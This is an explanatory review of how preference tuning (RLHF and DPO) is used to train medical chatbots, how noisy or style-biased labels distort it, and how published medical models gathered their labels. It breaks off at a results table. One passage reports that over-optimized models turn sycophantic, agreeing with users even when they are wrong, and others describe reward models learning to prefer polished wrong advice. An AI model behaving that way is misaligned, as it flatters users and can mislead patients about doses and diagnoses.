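# Tuning language models for medical advice on preference labels, and how far crowd-sourced labels can be trusted

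## How language models learn from preference labels

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same question, records which one a judge preferred, and trains the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Much of the helpful, polite manner of general chatbots comes from this training. Developers also use it on models that answer medical questions, where the judge may be a physician, a patient, a paid worker without medical training, another language model, or the voters on an online forum. One such forum is r/AskDocs, a section of Reddit where people post medical questions and anyone may reply, including doctors whose credentials the moderators have verified.

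A preference label records which of two answers a judge found better, and a preference pair is a question with its chosen and rejected answers. Physician labels come from doctors, and lay labels come from people without medical training. A developer can also infer labels from forum votes, which are not themselves comparisons, by treating the reply with more upvotes as the chosen one. Constructed pairs involve no judge, and their order comes from a rule, an answer key or another model. For example, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, took questions from medical board examinations, used the official answer as the chosen one and picked a wrong option at random as the rejected one.

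How far a developer can trust any of these labels depends on what a label records and on what the training does with it.

### Two answers to one patient

Suppose a patient with flu took two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol three hours ago, still feels dreadful, and asks whether she can take two more. A curt answer gives only the standard British advice, which is to leave at least four hours between doses and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. A kind answer offers sympathy, wrongly says that three hours is fine as long as she stays within eight tablets a day, points out that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and lists the symptoms that should send her to a doctor.

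A medical answer can be judged on at least four qualities. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people rated models' medical output, and their definitions are useful here. Correctness, which they call accuracy, means the answer is factually right, precise and free of errors. Clarity means the patient can easily understand it. Empathy means the answer recognizes and reflects the emotion in the patient's message. Safety is the absence of harm, whether from misinformation or another cause.

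Safety and correctness overlap but are not the same. The kind answer's one-hour error will rarely hurt a patient who respects the daily limit, and its remark about cold remedies might prevent an overdose that the curt answer would not. A sensible judge could therefore choose either answer. Her label is a single bit that records her choice but not her reasons, so a vote for the curt answer might reflect its correct interval or a dislike of long messages.

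Some preference labels record more than which answer the labeller preferred, but training tends to discard the extra detail. *Preference Data*, Lambert's textbook chapter on how developers gather such labels, describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. The developers still reduced each mark to a binary choice before training on it. Lambert also points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, so both answers can be wrong.

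Written guidelines can at least fix the order in which judges weigh the qualities. In *IIMedGPT*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025) had doctors and medical postgraduates judge answers for their Chinese medical model on safety first, then professionalism, then fluency, with a medical expert to settle disagreements. Their scheme counts accurate medical knowledge as part of safety and a friendly style as part of fluency, so a labeller who follows the rules should choose the curt answer about paracetamol. But a judge who simply preferred short answers would have produced the same training pair.

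### From imitation to reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. The first adjustment after that is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects questions with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each word of the good answer, given the question and the words before it. The model learns to imitate good answers, but even a thousand of them about paracetamol would not directly show it that "three hours is fine" is a bad one. Good answers are also expensive to collect, since a doctor needs far longer to write one than to pick the better of two.

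Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits that difference in effort. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In the usual version, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing their own, the developer takes two answers to each question from the fine-tuned model and asks a judge to pick one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score. A formula for paired comparisons from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices:

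$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, while a lead for $y_1$ of 0.5 gives 62%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

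Each answer gets a single score, $r$, which reflects how much weight the judges gave to correctness, clarity, empathy and safety, but those weights are not recorded. If half the judges care about the dose and half about the tone, the fitted score is a blend that may suit neither group.

In the last stage the model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scores well. The quantity to maximize is

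$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. In the second, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training began, normally the product of SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. In *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists what happens when optimization goes too far: scores keep rising while quality falls, answers become long-winded, and the model becomes sycophantic, tending to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

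The standard algorithm for this stage was proximal policy optimization (PPO). A later alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The group average replaces the estimate of how well a typical answer would do, which PPO has to train an extra network to make.

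### Direct preference optimization

Training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip both steps and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

The derivation is short. For any given score $r$, the model that maximizes the quantity above has an exact form. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

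$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible answer that is hopelessly expensive to compute. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the question, and both answers in a pair respond to the same question. When the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

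$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad \rho(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for "lose"). The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ compares an answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the frozen starting model. It is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if less likely. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

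With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on one pair starts at $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$, because the two models are identical and so both log-ratios and the margin are zero. Suppose training then raises the log-ratio to +2 for the chosen answer, making it about 7.4 times as likely as at the start, and lowers it to −1 for the rejected answer, making it about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is now $0.1 \times (2-(-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss has fallen to about 0.554.

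The size of $\beta$ determines how far the model must move from its starting point to fit the labels. Savage and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.5, the same shift would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.20, so the model can reach the same loss while staying much closer to its starting point.

Under this loss, each pair's influence on the model is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 after the step just described. Pairs that the model orders contrary to their labels therefore have more influence than pairs it already orders as labelled. This makes training efficient when the labels are right. But if a medical label is wrong and the model has learned the correct pattern from other pairs, the mislabelled pair has the most influence.

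The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, even though the chosen answer has become less likely in the first case. Lambert shows this drift in *Lecture 6* with a training run of Olmo 1B, a small open model. Training on correct advice can therefore make the model less likely to give it, as long as the probability of the wrong advice falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which no judge compared with the two in it.

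Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to get more out of other methods. DPO is attractive to a hospital or university group because it can be done with modest resources. Savage and colleagues did all their training on a single graphics processor, with fewer than 5,000 training examples per task.

### Random error and systematic bias

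A judge who is tired or hurried will sometimes click on the wrong answer. If such slips have nothing to do with what the answers contain, they amount to flipping each label with some fixed probability $e$. When a share $p$ of judges truly prefer the correct answer, the share of labels in its favour is

$$(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.35$, that comes to 0.62. Most labels still favour the correct answer, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 12. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the lead shrinks by exactly as much under DPO, since the best model DPO can reach on the flipped labels also prefers the correct answer with probability 0.62.

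Models are fairly robust to random labeling errors, which average out as more labels are added. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model stayed close to its clean-label performance when 25% of its training labels were random, but did little better than chance when all of them were. Scores on safety questions held up, while scores on reasoning and difficult conversations dropped more. This is a concern for medical advice, where many questions need reasoning.

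Now suppose the judges make no careless mistakes but favor polished writing. Let a polished style add 1.0 to an answer's score and correctness add 0.5. A polished wrong answer then scores 1.0 and a plain correct one 0.5, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the wrong answer wins about 62% of the time. A hundred votes would estimate that share to within about ten percentage points, and ten thousand to within about one, but collecting more votes would not make the correct answer more likely to win.

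In one of the two invented data sets, 62% of labels favour the right answer, and in the other 62% favour the wrong one. Someone who does not already know which answer is right cannot tell the two sets apart by counting labels.

Training then exaggerates the labellers' preference. A 62% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds between the two answers by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148. If the starting model wrote both equally often, the tuned model would write the favoured one more than 99% of the time. Real training stops short of that ideal but shifts the odds in the same direction. This helps if the labellers' errors are random slips, because most labels still favour the right answer and the tuned model would nearly always give it. But if labellers prefer polished answers, a modest majority for a wrong answer would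 make the model almost certain to give it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly argues that in RLHF the reward model memorizes errors in the labels and the reinforcement learning that follows amplifies them.

Polish can sway the people who label answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common faults in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and judges prefer fluent wrong answers. For the second, it recommends fact-checking, expert labels and answers tied to retrieved documents. Lambert's chapter on preference data adds formatting habits and the undue influence of an answer's opening words. He leaves open whether people should label answers to their own questions, because of the risk of sycophancy. Patients who rate replies to their own questions are in that position. Forum voters can also see how others have voted, so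 their errors are not independent.

A developer can remove the effect of polish after the labels are collected only if the data contain enough pairs in which the more polished answer is not the more correct one. If the correct answers are mostly also the well-written ones, a reward model can fit the labels equally well by scoring style, and the developer cannot tell from the labels that it has done so. Scoring each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria, is one way to keep the two qualities separate from the start.

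### Corrections for noisy labels

Researchers have published a good many repairs for unreliable preference labels. Two simple ones modify the DPO loss, and both start from an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$, the developer's estimate of $e$. Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell, hedges each label. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}'$ for the loss on the same pair with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Conservative DPO minimizes

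$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'$$

The plain loss on a single pair keeps falling however large the margin grows. The hedged version is lowest where $\sigma(\text{margin})=1-\varepsilon$. At a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 10%, that is a margin of about 2.2, and a larger margin raises the loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the hedged loss, averaged over random flips, does not equal the loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO does:

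$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The ordinary loss for the earlier pair was 0.554, and it would be 0.854 with the answers swapped. At a flip rate of 0.35, robust DPO assigns the pair a loss of 0.204 if the label is right and 1.204 if it is flipped. The label is right 65% of the time and flipped 35% of the time, so the weighted average is 0.554, the same as the ordinary loss.

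At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as plain DPO needs on clean labels, which is about eleven times as many when $\varepsilon$ is 0.35. With enough pairs, the method can do very well. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write favourable film reviews from 10,000 pairs, flipping each label with probability 0.4. Training on clean labels scored 0.99. On the flipped labels, plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. The experiment fitted the method's assumption perfectly, because the experimenters flipped the labels at random and at a known rate.

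The correction is exact when every pair has the same chance of a flipped label, whatever its answers contain, because the distortion then follows a known formula that a developer can reverse. If the observed share is 62% and the flip rate is 0.35, the estimated true preference is $(0.62-0.35)/(1-0.70)$, or 90%. This estimate is right for the tired judges but badly wrong for the judges who like polish. In their case, the same arithmetic reports a 90% preference for the polished wrong answer, because it treats the people who chose the correct answer as the ones who made mistakes.

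In practice nobody knows the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If the held-out labels come from the same judges as the training labels, they reflect the same taste, and cross-validation will not reveal it.

Later methods do not assume a single flip rate for all labels. *PORT* (2026) describes a growing field of methods that smooth the labels, filter out suspect pairs or give them less weight. *RE-PO* disputes the standard premise that all labels are equally reliable, because annotators differ in expertise and work from inconsistent instructions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip vary from pair to pair. This is reasonable because complex or ambiguous questions draw more disagreement, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling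 from Noisy Preference*. The paper estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences from Anthropic, are noisy.

These refinements handle difficult questions better, but most still need some sign of which labels are suspect. The obvious sign is that a label goes against the general pattern. Where most judges reward polish, the labels that favour plain, correct answers would look suspect.

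*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses bias directly by training the language model to reproduce a reward model's scores instead of fitting the raw choices. It reports results similar to DPO's on unbiased preference data and significantly better ones on biased data. This is encouraging, but the method can help only to the extent that the reward model is free of the same bias. If the reward model learned from judges who prefer polished answers, its scores will favor polished answers too. Correcting the bias requires information from outside the labels, such as a doctor's check of the dose.

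### Agreement between judges

The usual check on a set of labels is inter-rater agreement, the frequency with which independent judges give the same label. Raw agreement is simply the share of items on which two judges match. Some matches happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well. As *Beyond kappa* explains, it compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two judges would reach if their ratings were unrelated:

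$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement, $p_e$, depends on how often the judges use each category. If both say "yes" to almost everything, they will match on almost everything even when neither is paying attention, which leaves very little room for the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures.

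*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a neat demonstration with two examiners who each rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". The original ratings were nearly all "yes". The paper then rebalances them by hand and leaves the number of disagreements alone. (The chance figures in the table follow from the other columns.)

| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Examiners differ | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
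|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 52 | 1 | 7 | 88% | about 86% | 0.18 |
| Rebalanced ratings | 27 | 26 | 7 | 88% | about 50% | 0.77 |

The examiners differ on seven eyes in each row, yet on the usual verbal scales their agreement would be slight in one row and substantial in the other. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, all kappa-type measures share this weakness.

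In studies of medical chatbots, experts tend to give most answers good marks, and when ratings bunch together like this, kappa can be low even if the experts differ only slightly. In *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, most scores for advice about a rare thyroid cancer lay between 3.7 and 4.6 out of 5. Agreement on accuracy was 0.44 by the intraclass correlation, a related statistic for numerical ratings, and 0.64 by Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to bunching. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* uses the similar coefficient AC1 for the same reason. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* reports kappas of 0.02 for the accuracy and 0.05 for the safety of one chatbot's answers. The experts may have disagreed about nearly everything,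 or they may have given nearly everything high marks and differed only slightly. We can't tell which from the kappas without knowing how the ratings were spread.

This problem mostly doesn't affect preference labels. If the developer shuffles which answer appears on the left, judges choose "left" and "right" about equally often, so chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. For example, a raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of about 0.5.

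Random error clearly lowers agreement between judges. If each judge independently picks the correct answer 90% of the time, two judges agree on 82% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.64. With the 35% flip rate added, each picks the correct answer only 62% of the time, agreement falls to 53%, and kappa falls to about 0.06.

A shared bias can make judges agree more often while making their labels less accurate. If polish is worth 3.0 points instead of 1.0, and correctness is still worth 0.5, each judge picks the polished wrong answer over the plain right one 92% of the time. Two such judges agree on 86% of these pairs, for a kappa of 0.72, which most researchers would consider good enough to publish. That kappa is good evidence that the labels aren't random, but it isn't evidence that they are correct.

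The physicians who graded examination answers for Savage and colleagues agreed 97.2% of the time, but their task was to decide whether each response matched an answer key. Judges who choose between two replies to a worried patient have no such key. Checking whether these judges agree can reveal a shared bias only if some of them can notice what the others miss, as when doctors and chatbot users label the same answers.

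## Medical models trained on doctors' choices

Several teams have tuned medical models on what they call human or doctors' preferences. In some cases, doctors compared the answers. In others, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, compared them, or a rule set their order without any comparison. Each team tested its own model, so the published accounts are a better guide to how people collect such labels, and at what cost, than to how much the labels help.

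### Three internists and 147 conversations

The most detailed account is of LLaMA-Clinic, a model that writes doctors' notes. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*. They trained LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, to turn the transcript of a clinic visit into two parts of the note: the patient's complaint and its history ("Subjective"), and the doctor's reasoning and next steps ("Assessment and Plan").

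Doctors' choices entered the training late. The model first trained on hospital discharge summaries and then learned to imitate notes by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Next came three rounds of DPO on constructed pairs, in which Gemini's note was always the chosen one and the model's own attempt the rejected one. Over those rounds, the overlap in wording with Gemini's notes, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.52 for the Assessment and Plan and from 0.35 to 0.49 for the Subjective part. The doctors were therefore choosing among notes that already resembled Gemini's.

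For the last stage, the team took 147 conversations from a public collection and had the model write three versions of each part of a note. Three internal medicine physicians picked the best and worst versions, which became the chosen and rejected examples for a round of DPO. The updated model then wrote new notes, and the physicians chose again.

The labellers were told to choose the note that would be most helpful to a clinician, judged on readiness for use, correctness and format. The format was a "best practice" layout that the team's physicians had agreed on beforehand, because the reference notes in the public collection varied too much to imitate. Correctness meant only that the note matched the conversation, and the labellers were to "ignore any error related to medical knowledge" that the speakers had voiced. They could also make small corrections to the winning note. A correction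 shows the model which words were wrong, which a label alone can't do, but it also means that the model was learning partly from doctors' writing and not only from their choices. Wang and colleagues give no rule for settling disagreements and no figure for how closely the labellers agreed.

After the first round, two of the three labellers saw fewer invented details. The team stopped after the second round because labelling took more hours than any other step in building the model. The labellers also tended to prefer notes sampled at a low temperature, a setting that keeps a model close to its most probable words. Some of what they wanted could therefore be achieved just by changing that setting.

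The final test used 40 other conversations. Three more physicians scored notes by LLaMA-Clinic, Gemini and the three labellers, without knowing which was which. They rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes acceptable or better on every criterion 90.4% of the time. On readiness for use, its Assessment and Plan scored 0.1 points out of five higher than the physicians' (4.2 to 4.1 in the abstract, 4.1 to 4.0 in the results), but the team ran no significance test. Gemini scored highest on all three criteria. The labellers and the raters were all co-authors. More seriously, nobody scored the model before it was trained on the doctors' labels, so the test can't show how much the labels added to what the model had already learned from Gemini's notes.

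LLaMA-Clinic doesn't advise patients, but its training procedure would carry over to a model that does. Doctors would pick the best and worst of the current model's responses and correct the best one, and the process would repeat with the updated model. This would still take a lot of doctors' time, and correctness would have to be judged differently. A labeller can check a note against the transcript, but to check advice about paracetamol she has to know the right interval between doses or look it up. If a doctor in one of the conversations had said that three hours between doses was fine, the instructions would have told the labellers to leave that in the note. Wang and colleagues also suspect that physicians tolerate small errors in a note that needs little editing, since they will proofread it anyway. A patient at home can't proofread a chatbot's answer in the same way.

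### Ranked criteria in Chinese models

A year earlier, for *Zhongjing* (2023), Yang, Zhao and colleagues had six clinical physicians or medical postgraduates independently rank four answers meant for patients to each question. The labellers applied nine criteria in strict order of priority, starting with accuracy, then safety and ethics, and ending with a warm tone, which ruled out cold or very brief replies. When two labellers disagreed, a medical expert decided.

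Yang and colleagues report 20,000 items, half from the model's own training set. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so the data could hold 120,000 pairs if each item is a ranking, or 30,000 if each is a single answer. When all four answers were wrong, someone rewrote them as an admission that the model did not know, which was a sensible way to avoid choosing an answer that was only the least bad.

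The team then trained a reward model on the rankings, ran PPO, and compared the result with the same model without that stage. Safety and answer length improved most, while fluency and professionalism improved only a little. Yang and colleagues count the extra length as extra information. It may be, but the labelling criteria penalised short replies, and training on such rankings would make answers longer whether or not they contained more information. Medical experts rated safety, with GPT-4's ratings available to save effort, and GPT-4 alone rated the other qualities. Even after the extra stage, Zhongjing scored below ChatGPT on safety.

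Zhang and colleagues borrowed much of this scheme for IIMedGPT, including close copies of its safety-first criteria and expert referee. They labelled 15,000 items, 5,000 from outside the training set, and used DPO in place of a reward model and PPO. They report gains in every category after DPO, again with doctors grading safety and GPT-4 grading the rest.

One answer that Zhang and colleagues present as a success contains an error. A patient with diabetes and a blood pressure of 160/90 asks which drug to take. The Chinese answer suggests an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two standard classes of blood-pressure drug, but its first example is eplerenone, which belongs to neither class. The English translation has enalapril instead, which is an ACE inhibitor, so someone reading only the English wouldn't notice the error. A single answer can't discredit 15,000 labels, but criteria that put accuracy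 first should have discouraged this kind of error.

For MedGo, a model in use at Shanghai East Hospital, doctors marked about 10,000 answers to common clinical questions as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" instead of comparing answers (Zhang and An, 2024, *MedGo*). Zhang and An don't explain how they turned these verdicts on single answers into preference pairs. They could have sampled several answers per question and matched an accepted one with a rejected one, or asked another model to write the missing half of each pair. The only pair they print responds to "Hello" with a polite greeting as the chosen answer and a rude dismissal as the rejected one. It probably illustrates the file format and doesn't show what the doctors objected to.

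MedGo answered 78.6% of the team's own multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for the model it was built on. MedGo had three further stages of training, and no test measures the effect of the last stage alone. The hospital now collects about 1,000 pieces of feedback a day, so ten days of ordinary use produce about as many judgments as the original training set contained. This is much cheaper than having doctors set aside time to label data, although they rate only the questions that come up in their work.

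### GPT-4 in the doctor's place

*Hippocrates* (Acikgoz, İnce and colleagues, 2024) describes its 15,258 training samples as a "medical doctor preference dataset". Patients had asked the questions on iCliniq, an online consultation site, and each question had answers from a doctor, ChatGPT and ChatDoctor, an early medical chatbot. GPT-4 picked the best answer, following instructions adapted from those medical professionals had used to assess Google's Med-PaLM. This cost $120, or less than a cent per sample. A doctor spending one minute on each sample would have needed more than 250 hours.

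Two doctors then labelled 250 of the samples themselves:

| Judges | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the first doctor | 68.9% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 and the second doctor | 83.6% | 0.67 |
| The two doctors | 70.8% | 0.42 |

Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can mimic doctors well enough that doctors' labels may be unnecessary. GPT-4 did disagree with these doctors about as often as they disagreed with each other. But the doctors disagreed on three samples in ten, so their level of agreement is an easy standard to meet, and nobody established who was right. The choices that GPT-4 and the second doctor had in common may reflect good judgement or a preference for polished writing. GPT-4 may also have favoured the answers by ChatGPT, a closely related model.

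The preference step did not help on examinations. Average accuracy over six sets of questions fell from 53.0% to 52.5% in the version built on LLaMA-2 and from 61.1% to 59.6% in the one built on Mistral, another open model. The first drop is negligible, since it comes almost entirely from three questions in two small sets. The second is harder to dismiss, because accuracy fell by 2.2 points on a set of 4,183 questions and by 3.6 points on one of 1,273. The team presented models without the step as its best. Examinations were an odd test of the step, though, because the pairs taught the models which reply to a patient was better, and multiple-choice questions can measure a loss of knowledge but not whether replies improved.

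In *Aqulia-Med LLM*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an even larger role in building the preference data for their model, Aquila-Med. They asked it to answer each question as a professional and helpful doctor, then to judge whether its own answer or the original was better. It judged fluency, relevance, completeness and medical proficiency, with no separate criterion for safety. This produced 9,019 pairs, which the team describes as aligned with human preferences, although no human took part in the choice. They added another 3,708 pairs, built from examination answer keys by the method Savage and colleagues used, to keep the model from forgetting medical facts while it learned to converse.

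After DPO, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 53.1% on one set of examination questions and barely changed on two others. GPT-4 also rated the model's conversations higher on the same four qualities it had used to pick the winners. Its marking scheme gave the lowest score for medical proficiency to answers in plain language without medical terms, though a patient might well have rated those answers highest.

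HuatuoGPT, a Chinese model from 2023, is an early example of the same approach. In the published version of *HuatuoGPT, Towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, its developers call their method reinforcement learning from mixed feedback. Its reward model is meant to combine the fluency and detail of ChatGPT's answers with the way doctors question a patient. Yang and colleagues describe the feedback as coming from ChatGPT, although the word "mixed" suggests that doctors supplied some of it. According to *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (2023), GPT-4, one of the graders, preferred the model to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free ChatGPT, in over 60% of longer conversations, but rated it below GPT-4 itself on nearly every type of question.

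### Gains without a control

The reports differ in how they collected labels and also in how they tested the result:

| System | What set the order of the answers | Amount of data | Who or what graded the model | Compared with and without the preference step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Clinic (last stage) | Three physicians | 147 conversations, two rounds | Three other physicians | No |
| Zhongjing | Six doctors and postgraduates | 20,000 items | Experts for safety, GPT-4 for the rest | Yes |
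| IIMedGPT | Doctors and postgraduates | 15,000 items | Doctors for safety, GPT-4 for the rest | Yes |
| MedGo | Doctors' verdicts on single answers, paired in some unstated way | About 10,000 verdicts | Answer keys and standard benchmarks | No |
| Hippocrates | GPT-4, with 250 samples checked by two doctors | 15,258 samples | Answer keys | Yes |
| Aquila-Med | GPT-4 for most pairs, answer keys for the rest | 12,727 pairs | Answer keys and GPT-4 | Yes |

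Even where the last column has a "yes", the comparison is weaker than it looks, because preference tuning changes two things at once. The model learns which answer won, and it also trains on new text. GPT-4 wrote much of that text for Aquila-Med. A model that merely imitated the chosen answers would also have sounded more like GPT-4, and GPT-4 might have rated it just as highly.

The four "yes" reports compare the finished model with the same model before preference training. They lack a control model trained by SFT on only the chosen answers, for just as long. If the DPO model beat that control, the improvement would be due to the comparison between chosen and rejected answers.

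Training results can also vary by chance. While the LLaMA-Clinic team was still looking for stable settings, one version's overlap with the reference notes dropped from 0.51 to 0.33 between the second and third rounds of DPO, although the method hadn't changed. The team noticed the problem because it was testing many versions. Comparing a single model before and after training can't show whether a change like that is due to chance or to the labels.

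The tests of Zhongjing and IIMedGPT used the same criteria that had guided the labellers in training, so a good score shows that the labels moved the model in the intended direction. Neither team tested whether patients would understand the answers better or come to less harm.

### Pairs that nobody chose

LLaMA-2 and the other base models in these reports are long out of date, and so is GPT-4 as a judge. Some newer projects, such as ClinAlign, still start from clinicians' preferences, and some developers now train on criteria that physicians write. But a large share of recent medical DPO uses constructed pairs. Expert labels are expensive, as *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) explains, so developers commonly use the reference answer they already have as the preferred one. Medical examples in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded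 Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) include a system that retrieves ready-made pairs of reports from its training database and another that ranks a model's outputs by an automatic score.

Papers still use the language of human preference after this change. *LDP* (2025), on a model that writes diagnostic reports, describes a "clinical preference dataset" in which the rejected reports are the base model's own output. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) also states that it aims to match human preferences, but it uses the doctor's answer as the rejected example and a more soothing version of that answer as the chosen one.

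These two and the six systems in the table make eight whose makers refer to human, expert or clinical preference. Doctors compared answers for three of them. For MedGo, it is unclear how the doctors' verdicts were turned into preference pairs. For the other four, a model or a rule chose the preferred answer. The eight are not a random sample of the field, but they are reason enough to check who or what chose the answers before trusting the phrase "doctor preference".

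Constructed pairs have legitimate uses. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes DxDirector-7B, a model designed to lead a diagnosis step by step. At each step, the developers gave possible next moves a reward score, trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one, and continued from the best move. This produced 23,608 training samples from 2,000 cases, which is more step-by-step labelling than most hospitals could ask of their doctors.

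If the chosen answer is always a reference text and the rejected one always a model's attempt, the two will always differ in style but only sometimes in medical content. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, which studies models that read medical images, finds that DPO on such pairs rewards style and puts little reward on the medical phrases. The model gets better at telling chosen from rejected answers, but its clinical accuracy stalls, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. In *MedLLM* (2026), DPO on a very small text model similarly widened the margin between correct and incorrect answers sharply but hardly changed the model's accuracy.

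## Controlled tests of preference tuning on medical accuracy

A few teams have measured what preference tuning adds to medical accuracy by training copies of one base model in several ways and giving them all the same test. Almost all of them used an answer key, a patient's record or another model to determine the chosen answer, rather than having a doctor compare two answers, so the results provide little evidence about physicians' judgement. The results do show what the training does under favourable conditions, when the chosen answer is usually correct.

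### SFT and DPO on four tasks

For each of four tasks, Savage and colleagues tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) with SFT, then trained the best version of each further with DPO. In classification, the model had to tell urinary tract infections from cases with white blood cells in the urine but no symptoms, and the rejected answer was the wrong diagnosis. In triage, it sorted patients' messages to Stanford clinics by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. One physician on the team had labeled the messages beforehand, and the rejected answer was the label that physician had not picked.

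The clinical reasoning task used the board examination questions described earlier, but the model had to write its own answer instead of picking an option. For summaries of discharge notes, GPT-4 wrote the chosen version and Llama 2, a weaker model, wrote the rejected one. GPT-4 also graded the results.

| Task and measure | Model | Untuned | SFT | SFT, then DPO | p-value, DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
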